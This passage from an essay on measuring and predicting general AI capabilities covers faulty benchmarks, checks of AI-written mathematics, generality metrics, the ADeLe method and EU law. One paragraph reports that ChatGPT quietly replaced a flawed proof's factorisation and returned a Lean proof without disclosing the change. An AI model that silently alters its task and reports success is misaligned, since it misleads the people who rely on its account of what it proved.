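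The evaluators' predictions need a fair baseline, because if the model succeeds at 90 per cent of the new tasks, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time. Chan suggests comparing the evaluators with people who know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. He acknowledges that running more tests might be a better use of the effort, but his method has the advantage of measuring whether the evaluators understand the model well enough to predict its results on tasks they haven't tried. The new tasks still include only those that somebody thought of.

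### Faulty tests

A tester can mark answers reliably only if the answer key is right. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists, with answers that a program can mark. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Not every error necessarily changed the correct answer, but where the key was wrong, a model that solved the problem got no credit. Writing a correct key for problems this hard is evidently difficult, even though marking takes almost no effort once the key exists.

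Tests of programming have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from software projects. The model writes a fix, and a computer runs test cases to check whether the program now works correctly. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after paying experienced programmers to remove unsuitable problems. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had test cases that reject correct solutions. A test case might do this by requiring a function name that is not in the instructions.

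OpenAI audited those problems because models failed them, so the other 362 may not be as bad. Still, the 82 faulty problems are 16 per cent of the whole set, which is more than the gap between many competing models. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would make their scores too high. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of a newer alternative, SWE-bench Pro, is broken too.

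Such faults matter more as models improve, so a test that is good enough for weak models may be misleading for strong ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of a test's problems are faulty and reject every answer. A model that solves 30 per cent of the sound problems will score 27 per cent, and faulty problems will cause about one in seven of its failures. A model that solves all the sound problems will score 90 per cent, and faulty problems will cause all of its failures.

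A test may also contain too few hard tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer, which is too few to measure a model's success rate on such tasks precisely. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each of the five will solve four or more about 19 per cent of the time. A model with an 80 per cent chance will solve three or fewer about 26 per cent of the time, so the worse model may score higher.

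For this reason, METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it places Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but the suite can't show how much more.

### Who can mark new mathematics

The tester of an open problem has no answer key. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems and says their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), staff helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. They could do that for ten results, but the next release was far larger.

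On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

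Reports differ on who found the mistakes. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

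These manuscripts have to wait for human readers. Infobae reports that one mathematician would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them, and that another couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem of theirs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, whereas experts can need months or years to review a major proof. Checking these manuscripts can take far longer than producing them, which is the opposite of factoring.

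Lean, a program that checks proofs, can make a proof easier to check than to produce, as is usually the case. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalisation and verification took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, and a computer rather than an expert in fluid flow verified the individual steps.

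Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. By Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ or the same equation with a higher power. If someone formalized the theorem without excluding zero, a program could "disprove" it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed such a match for OpenAI's results. Comparing two statements is usually much less work than reading a long proof, but it takes someone who knows the field and its definitions.

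A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof of the claim.

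They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but it matters much less to the claim that OpenAI's system can solve the problem, because one correct proof is enough.

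With a formal proof, then, a tester can confirm an ability they lack. If the proof is informal, checking it takes a lot of time and much of the skill that went into writing it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

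The October manuscripts support a lower bound on the system's ability more firmly than an expected score. About 156 of the results have Lean proofs, and even a handful of those with correct statements would show that the system can solve open problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, but Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63 per cent of the 372, which would lower the rate to about 6 per cent. Some of those solutions may be wrong, and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI didn't consider worth publishing. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems on which the model failed, which would make the rate easier to estimate.

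### What testing costs

Running an existing test is cheap compared with training. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $357,000 in total. Epoch AI limits spending to $300 per problem, so one model's attempt at all 68 Erdős problems costs at most $20,400. OpenAI has not published what Astra cost to train, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. ARC Prize's 12 runs cost less than 0.4 per cent of that.

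A full comparison would also include the work of creating the test. ARC Prize's figures cover the cost of running the model, but not of designing the games or trying them out on people. Developers seldom publish their total spending on evaluation, including staff and outside experts, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost of having mathematicians read all 722 manuscripts. These costs could be much larger than the cost of computing.

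Testing a system probably still costs less money than training it, even when the test tasks are long. Suppose METR wanted 100 new tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, and had three people attempt each one to establish how long it takes. The attempts would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person. At $100 an hour, they would cost $1.2 million, about 1 per cent of what GPT-4 cost.

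Time is a bigger problem than money. The organisers would have to invent the tasks, find people with the right skills, wait for them to finish and check that the marking was fair, whereas a developer can train a new model in a few months. If nobody expected an ability, the organisers can't start until someone notices it. Testing a model is usually much cheaper than training it, but a valid test of a new ability may not be ready until after the model is. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath came about 19 months after the benchmark's first release, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after that benchmark's release. In the meantime, developers released several generations of models and reported their scores on both.

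## How generality can make a system easier to predict

Testers would need fewer new tests if they could use a system's success at one kind of task to predict how it would do at others. Whether they can depends partly on what "general" means. Some definitions imply only that a more general system has more abilities to predict. But under at least one definition, a fully general system is so regular that a forecaster can tell whether it will succeed at a task by knowing how hard the task is.

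### Three definitions of generality

The simplest definition of generality is breadth. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. So a system that can do 1,000 tasks is more general than one that can do ten. But the definition doesn't cover how the tasks are related, so someone who has checked 999 of them may still know nothing about whether the system can do the last one.

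Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It scores an agent π by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments therefore count for more, as they do for AIXI.

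No computer can calculate this score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to the true value but can never confirm that it has reached it. Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification for the weights.

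A forecaster also can't tell from the total where the rewards came from. Suppose there were only four environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An agent that succeeds only in the first would score 1/2, and so would an agent that fails in the first and succeeds in the other three.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish how much an agent can do (its capability) from how evenly it does it (its generality). They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty and at none beyond it. An assistant that could handle every simple request and nothing harder would be very general but not very capable.

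Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h. Its capability is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

and its spread is

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²),

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. Generality is 1/S. The spread is zero when all the successes are at the easy end, and it grows as they scatter towards harder tasks.

Here are four imaginary agents, tested on tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 8. The last column gives the Brier score of the best forecast that uses only a task's difficulty, where 0 is perfect:

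| Success rate | Capability | Spread | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to difficulty 4, then 0% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls steadily from 100% to 0% | 4 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| 50% at every difficulty | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0% up to difficulty 4, then 100% | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |

All four agents succeed at half the tasks, so they have the same average score. The first agent is fully general, and a forecaster who knows how hard a task is can always predict correctly whether this agent will succeed. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. The third agent is as capable as the first, but knowing how hard a task is doesn't help predict whether this agent will succeed.

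The last agent is the least general of the four, but its results are perfectly predictable if you know that it fails at every easy task. So an agent can be predictable from difficulty without being fully general, although full generality is enough to make it predictable.

### Choosing a measure of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' result depends on a measure of difficulty that forecasters can apply before they run the system. The measure also has to reflect how hard tasks are for that system. METR's time horizons, for example, measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. This works to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models.

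Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their definition to a test in which people and computer programs had to complete series of letters. They rated the difficulty of each series by the length and running time of the program needed to generate it. Two of the computer solvers looked for arithmetic progressions, such as moving forward by the same number of letters each time. These two solved some hard series of that type but failed at simple series with other patterns, so they were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people.

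The results for rats were even less regular. In an experiment on memory for smells, each rat had to tell a new odour from one it had smelled before, as the number of odours to remember rose to as many as 72. Most rats did about equally well however many there were, so the number of odours did little to predict whether a rat would succeed, even though more odours were expected to make the task harder.

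The choice of difficulty measure can also change which system is the most general. The researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When they rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, a type of decision tree was the most general. When they instead used the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a different kind of program was the most general. So a claim that a system is general in this sense should specify the measure of difficulty as well as the tasks.

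### Scores that move together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is another reason to expect regularity. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and proposed a common factor, g, to explain it. If benchmark scores rise and fall together closely enough, one number per model can summarise most of the differences between models.

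Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a number of this kind. It uses the S-shaped curve from the theory of testing, and gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the published scores together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their results.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used common factors for forecasting in their 2024 paper on "observational scaling laws". They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, instead of training a series of small ones, and reduced the scores to a few underlying abilities. Within a family of models, these abilities rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Someone who knows the training compute of a new model in the family can therefore estimate its abilities, and from them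 its scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) write in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this method can forecast average scores only on benchmarks that the researchers have already analysed.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found only one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two, a general capability and a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

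In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team blames the disagreement on the choice of models and tests. The statistical methods rely on differences among the models in a sample, so they can't detect an ability that all of the models have or that all of them lack. The factors may therefore change with each new generation of models. Burnham's tests were also mostly about reasoning and mathematics. The team makes a similar complaint about the Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

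The ADeLe Team has a rival method to promote, but its explanation is convincing. The number of factors depends on which models and tests are analysed, and there may be no single correct number. This may not matter much when forecasting average performance over many benchmarks. It matters more for a model that is unusually strong in one area, because a single overall score will hide that strength.

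Common factors also describe differences between models, so they don't show that any one model performs evenly. Suppose each new model gets ten more questions right than the last on both a history test and an algebra test. The two scores will be perfectly correlated, even if each model's mistakes are scattered at random among easy and hard questions. Individuals can also be general when there is no strong common factor. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, no common factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in the results, yet some people were very general, in that they solved the easier mazes and failed only at the harder ones.

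### How ADeLe works

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular question. Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. It rates the demands of a question and the abilities of a model on the same 18 scales, rather than using a single scale of difficulty.

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums in one question are no harder mathematically than a single sum, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

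Each scale has a rubric, a written guide with examples for every level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5, though the researchers haven't yet calibrated the levels on real populations. In one of their examples, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

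GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the questions. The final collection has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, rated the questions nearly as well.

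The researchers then have a model answer the questions. To measure its knowledge of natural science, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50 per cent. Repeating this for every scale gives 18 numbers, the model's ability profile.

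Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had added many copies of the hardest questions, its average score would have fallen below 40 per cent. Its ability would have stayed at 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would have been the same.

To see how such a curve produces a forecast, apply the S-shaped formula to a single scale, with θ for the model's ability, d for the demand of a new question and k for the steepness. The probability of success is

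P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d))).

Suppose that a model's ability, θ, is 3.5 and k is 2. At a demand of 2, the exponent is −3 and the model has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance is 50 per cent at a demand of 3.5 and about 5 per cent at a demand of 5. The model can therefore still fail at a demand of 2 and occasionally succeed at a demand of 5.

Most questions require several abilities, and strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that requires those abilities at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the question requires level 4.

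The profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek reasoning model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. These are its results on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Moderate reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning, but much more scientific knowledge |
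| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | High reasoning |

On the ADeLe scales, the first and last scores both fit a model that can reason up to a certain level of difficulty, though either score alone might lead someone to conclude simply that the model can reason, from the first, or that it can't, from the last. A single scale of difficulty would not be enough, because the model did slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy even though GPQA requires less reasoning.

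### How accurate the forecasts were

Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. For their main forecasts, they trained a random forest for each model instead of comparing profiles and demands by hand. A random forest is a standard program that combines many decision trees. Each one was trained on the ratings of the questions and the model's record of right and wrong answers, and then forecast the model's chance of correctly answering questions left out of its training data.

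The forecasts were scored with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A forecaster who knows only the model's average accuracy also scores 0.5, because they give every question the same probability.

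For new questions from familiar tasks, the average was 0.84. It fell to 0.81 when the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, and to 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. At 0.75, about one pair in four was in the wrong order, so single-task predictions were useful but far from certain.

The probabilities were more accurate than this may suggest. Among questions with a forecast of about 70 per cent, for example, the model should answer about 70 per cent correctly. The typical gap between the forecast and the actual share of correct answers was 1 percentage point for familiar tasks, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. Averaging the forecasts over a set of questions can therefore give an expected score, even though many individual answers remain in doubt.

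The researchers compared ADeLe mainly with a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to predict success from the text of the question. This model did as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and lost more accuracy than ADeLe on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics chip, while training the random forest took about four seconds on a laptop processor once the ratings existed. The language model probably learned details of particular benchmarks that didn't help it predict success on others.

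Larger models were often easier to predict. The ADeLe Team gives these AUROC figures for the Llama models, in order of size, and three of OpenAI's:

| Model | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 11B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 90B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 |
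| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The Llama results are what we would expect if larger models were more general in Hernández-Orallo's sense. They could also arise because lucky guesses, which can't be predicted, probably make up more of a weak model's correct answers. The most capable model here, o1, was harder to predict than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of predicting strong models to a shortage of very hard questions. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the researchers removed about 12 per cent of the questions after checking whether two AI graders agreed about GPT-4o's answers.

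Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The closest figure in the results is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, but that is for familiar tasks, and it doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the forecasts were right.

The newest of the 15 models came out around the start of 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Microsoft mentions GPT-5's gains in reasoning but doesn't report how accurately ADeLe forecasts its performance. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of ADeLe's scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions that are cheaper to run. This suggests that other researchers find the ratings useful, but it doesn't test whether ADeLe's forecasts work for newer models.

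### When easy tasks go wrong

A model that was fully general in Hernández-Orallo's sense would never solve a hard task and fail at an easier one. In 2024, several groups showed that the models of the time regularly failed in this way.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The models tended to fail more often on questions that people found harder. But as developers made the models larger and trained them to follow instructions, most of the improvement came on the hard questions. Even the best models still made mistakes on easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely trust them.

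Zhe Yang and colleagues also tested whether models that can solve a question can solve a strictly easier one. When GPT-4 could solve the harder question in a pair, it solved the easier one 92 per cent of the time, so a forecaster who assumed it always would have been wrong in roughly one such case in 12. Stronger models were usually more consistent, and GPT-4 was the most consistent of those tested.

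These failure rates come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they don't show how often models on sale in 2026 fail. Performance is still uneven, though. In Kapoor and colleagues' App Store trial, the agent built the app but lost track of some login details.

ADeLe partly explains why models fail at tasks that look easy. A question with simple mathematics may also be long, oddly worded or full of irrelevant information. A model that seems erratic when difficulty is measured on a single scale may therefore be fairly regular when it is measured on 18. Crude measurement accounts for only some of the unevenness, because forecasts that use all the ratings still often put questions in the wrong order.

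### What people expect of a model

Most users have no ability profile to consult, so they watch a model do a few things and guess what else it can do, much as they would with a person. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, and it is natural to assume the same of a model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes current AI systems as largely unpredictable for people, especially compared with human performance.

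Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 judgements covering 79 tasks. Participants saw whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then judged whether that person or model would answer another correctly. The researchers compared the pattern of these judgements with what language models could do. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

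Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $20, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than about 95 per cent of the time. A strong model solves a calculus problem, and its users conclude that it will get 99 per cent of simple sums right. In fact it gets 90 per cent right, and they lose an average of $1.10 per sum. A weaker model fails at the calculus problem, so its users don't trust it with sums and lose nothing.

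The models in this experiment are also out of date, and people have had two more years to learn what language models are like. But the problem could get worse as models improve. If failures on easy tasks become rare, users may stop checking for them, even in cases where one mistake would do serious harm.

### Where the scales run out

ADeLe gives good support for forecasts of expected scores and some weaker support for predictions about single tasks. It can make these predictions for a task that nobody listed in advance, once somebody has written the task down and rated its demands. It doesn't provide an upper bound on what a system can do, partly because its collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. The best of the 15 models still had a success rate well above zero at level 5, and some of the estimated abilities were above 5, based on extending the curve beyond the questions.

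The researchers also fixed the end of the curve by adding an invented point, with a success rate of zero at level 20, and giving it half of the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to stabilise the curve, but it assumes that every model eventually fails, whereas an upper bound would have to show where. For a model with an ability of 5.5 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts less than a 1 per cent chance of success at a demand of 8. The collection has no questions rated 8, so this prediction has not been tested.

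The profiles also describe models under particular conditions. The models answered questions in text without tools, and o1 ran at its "low" reasoning-effort setting. Zhou and colleagues chose questions with clear answers that software could mark, which excludes most long projects. Their scales don't fully cover navigation, and they leave out images and robotics. A model could score low on all 18 scales and still do something impressive with a better harness or an ability that none of the rubrics describes.

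## How generality can leave the range of abilities open

ADeLe can forecast how a model will do at a task only after somebody has written the task down. The maker of a narrow product does most of that work before selling it. For example, a company that sells software for finding broken wrists in X-rays has to specify which patients, X-ray machines and fractures the software is for, and a hospital can then test it on a fair sample of such images. Nobody can write a complete description of this kind for a model that people will also use to draft contracts, plan holidays and fix code.

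### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law relies on such descriptions. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the conditions of use. It defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. For the X-ray software, performance is close to an expected score on a set of tasks supplied by the company. The article also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which might include a hurried doctor using the software on ankles.

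The Act's first draft did not cover general-purpose models, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The final definition requires that a model be broad and that other companies can build it into many kinds of product. A general-purpose system is based on such a model and can serve "a variety of purposes". The Act's idea of performance is hard to apply to such a system because the definitions don't list the purposes. A provider could write "general assistance" in the documentation, but no tester could draw a fair sample of tasks from that phrase.

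In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it is "not feasible" to list precisely what a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose, so it looks at training compute instead. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, would meet both criteria.

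The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions, so in unusual cases somebody still has to find out what the model can do. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it can do many different things.

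Compute is a useful measure because developers know it before training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify officials within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, and then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. Compute is a crude but sensible way to decide which models need the most testing, though it doesn't show which abilities to test for.

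Intended purpose becomes useful again when a company builds a narrow product on a general model. A hospital can test a tool that summarises X-ray reports much as it would test any other software. But as the role-play game built on GPT-3 showed, a product's purpose doesn't limit what the model inside it can do. The idea of foreseeable misuse doesn't solve this problem, because people can foresee misuse of an ability only if they suspect the model has it.

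### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter published in 2014, argued that general systems would need a different kind of safety check. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI. He and Yudkowsky start with a toaster, whose designers think about how bread will react to the heating element. If they haven't thought about cloth, a toaster with cloth in it may catch fire. The argument has four premises:

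- Engineers make ordinary machines safe by working out in advance what could happen to them.
- A general system will act in situations that its designers never thought of, including some that no person has ever met.
- In those situations, nobody can list the good actions beforehand, because whether an action is good depends on its consequences.
- If the system foresees consequences better than its designers do, they can't predict which action it will choose.

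They conclude that designers can't verify that the system behaves safely in every context, and must instead verify what it is trying to do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use human life as evidence that nobody can list the good actions. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and no short description covers them all, although the goal is easy to state. People have also walked on the Moon, even though none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that the resulting assurance sounds odd, and compare it to that of an engineer who promises that a new aeroplane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, or whether it will flap its wings. They accept that such a promise is worthless unless there is some way to tell it from wishful thinking.

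The contrast with ordinary engineering is a little too sharp. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge also failed to foresee its collapse, even though a bridge has a narrow purpose. But the claim that general systems would end up in situations nobody had planned for has held up well. GPT-3 could do fantasy role-play, and the things players then used role-play for, without OpenAI's developers having to think of them first.

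The conclusion is less secure. Even if nobody can check every case, evaluators can check a sample and estimate how well the system will do on average, though they can't guarantee how it will do in each case. How much that helps depends on how much harm a failure would do. An assistant that gives a bad answer once in 1,000 requests may be fine for planning holidays, but the same rate would be unacceptable for a system that controls a power station. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are thinking about systems of the second kind, for which a good average is not enough.

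Verifying what a system is trying to do may also be harder than hoped. Programmers write a chess program's goal into its code, but a language model's weights come from a search, and developers can't yet reliably read the model's goals from them.

Even verifying a system's goal would only establish its propensity, meaning what it tends to try to do. In 1996, an early version of IBM's chess program Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two. An improved version beat him in 1997. Both versions had the goal of winning, so their programmers needed other evidence, such as results against strong opponents, to judge how likely they were to succeed.

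### Counting the combinations

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about machines that nobody had built. People were already using general models by 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues contrasted the models' predictable loss with their unpredictable abilities. At that time, nine months before ChatGPT's release, developers had only a few large models to learn from.

Some surprising abilities, such as GPT-3's addition, appeared on known tests, and techniques such as hinting can now make some of these surprises less likely. Better extrapolation doesn't help with uses that nobody has tested for. OpenAI's chief scientist had the same difficulty in 2026, when he couldn't name the abilities that the next fall in loss would bring.

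There may be a great many untested abilities, because most useful tasks require several skills at once. Explaining a tax form in Polish to a worried customer takes some knowledge of tax, good Polish and tact. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills and a task can require any five of them. The number of possible sets is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A tester who tried one set per second would need about 261,000 years. Testing the 1,000 skills separately at the same speed would take 17 minutes.

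The figure of 8.25 trillion is only an illustration, since there is no agreed way to divide a model's ability into 1,000 skills, and many of the sets wouldn't make a sensible task. More importantly, the size of the number doesn't show that an expected score is impossible to estimate. Results on different sets may be related. If a model succeeds whenever it is good enough at each of the five skills in a set, a tester can measure the 1,000 skills separately and work out the result for every set. ADeLe relies on a similar idea, with 18 scales instead of 1,000 skills. A tester can also estimate the average score from a random sample, as with Burden's ten billion combinations.

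Exceptions are much harder to find. Suppose the model does well at everything except tasks that need both legal reasoning and Polish. Only about one five-skill set in 50,000 includes both, so a random sample of 1,000 sets has a 2 per cent chance of including even one. A tester who suspected that some pairs of skills interfere with each other could test all 499,500 pairs, though this would be tedious. If the exception needs five particular skills, only one set in 8.25 trillion includes them all, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. The same arithmetic applies to a hidden strength, such as a dangerous ability that appears only when several ordinary skills are combined.

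So the counting argument depends on how regular the model is, as with the six self-driving cars in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. Experiments can show how regular it is, which counting combinations can't do. ADeLe's partial success on new benchmarks suggests that combinations share a good deal of structure, but not enough to rule out surprises.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

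Deep Blue's programmers could not write down a move for every chess position it might face, because there are far too many. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that a program made this way could not have found better moves than its programmers, who were not champions. The programmers instead had Deep Blue work out the consequences of its moves. This meant they could not predict its exact moves, but they had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

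Yudkowsky calls this situation Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't realistically write characters much more intelligent than themselves. You can be unsure what a more capable agent will do and still be confident about the result.

Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

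1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

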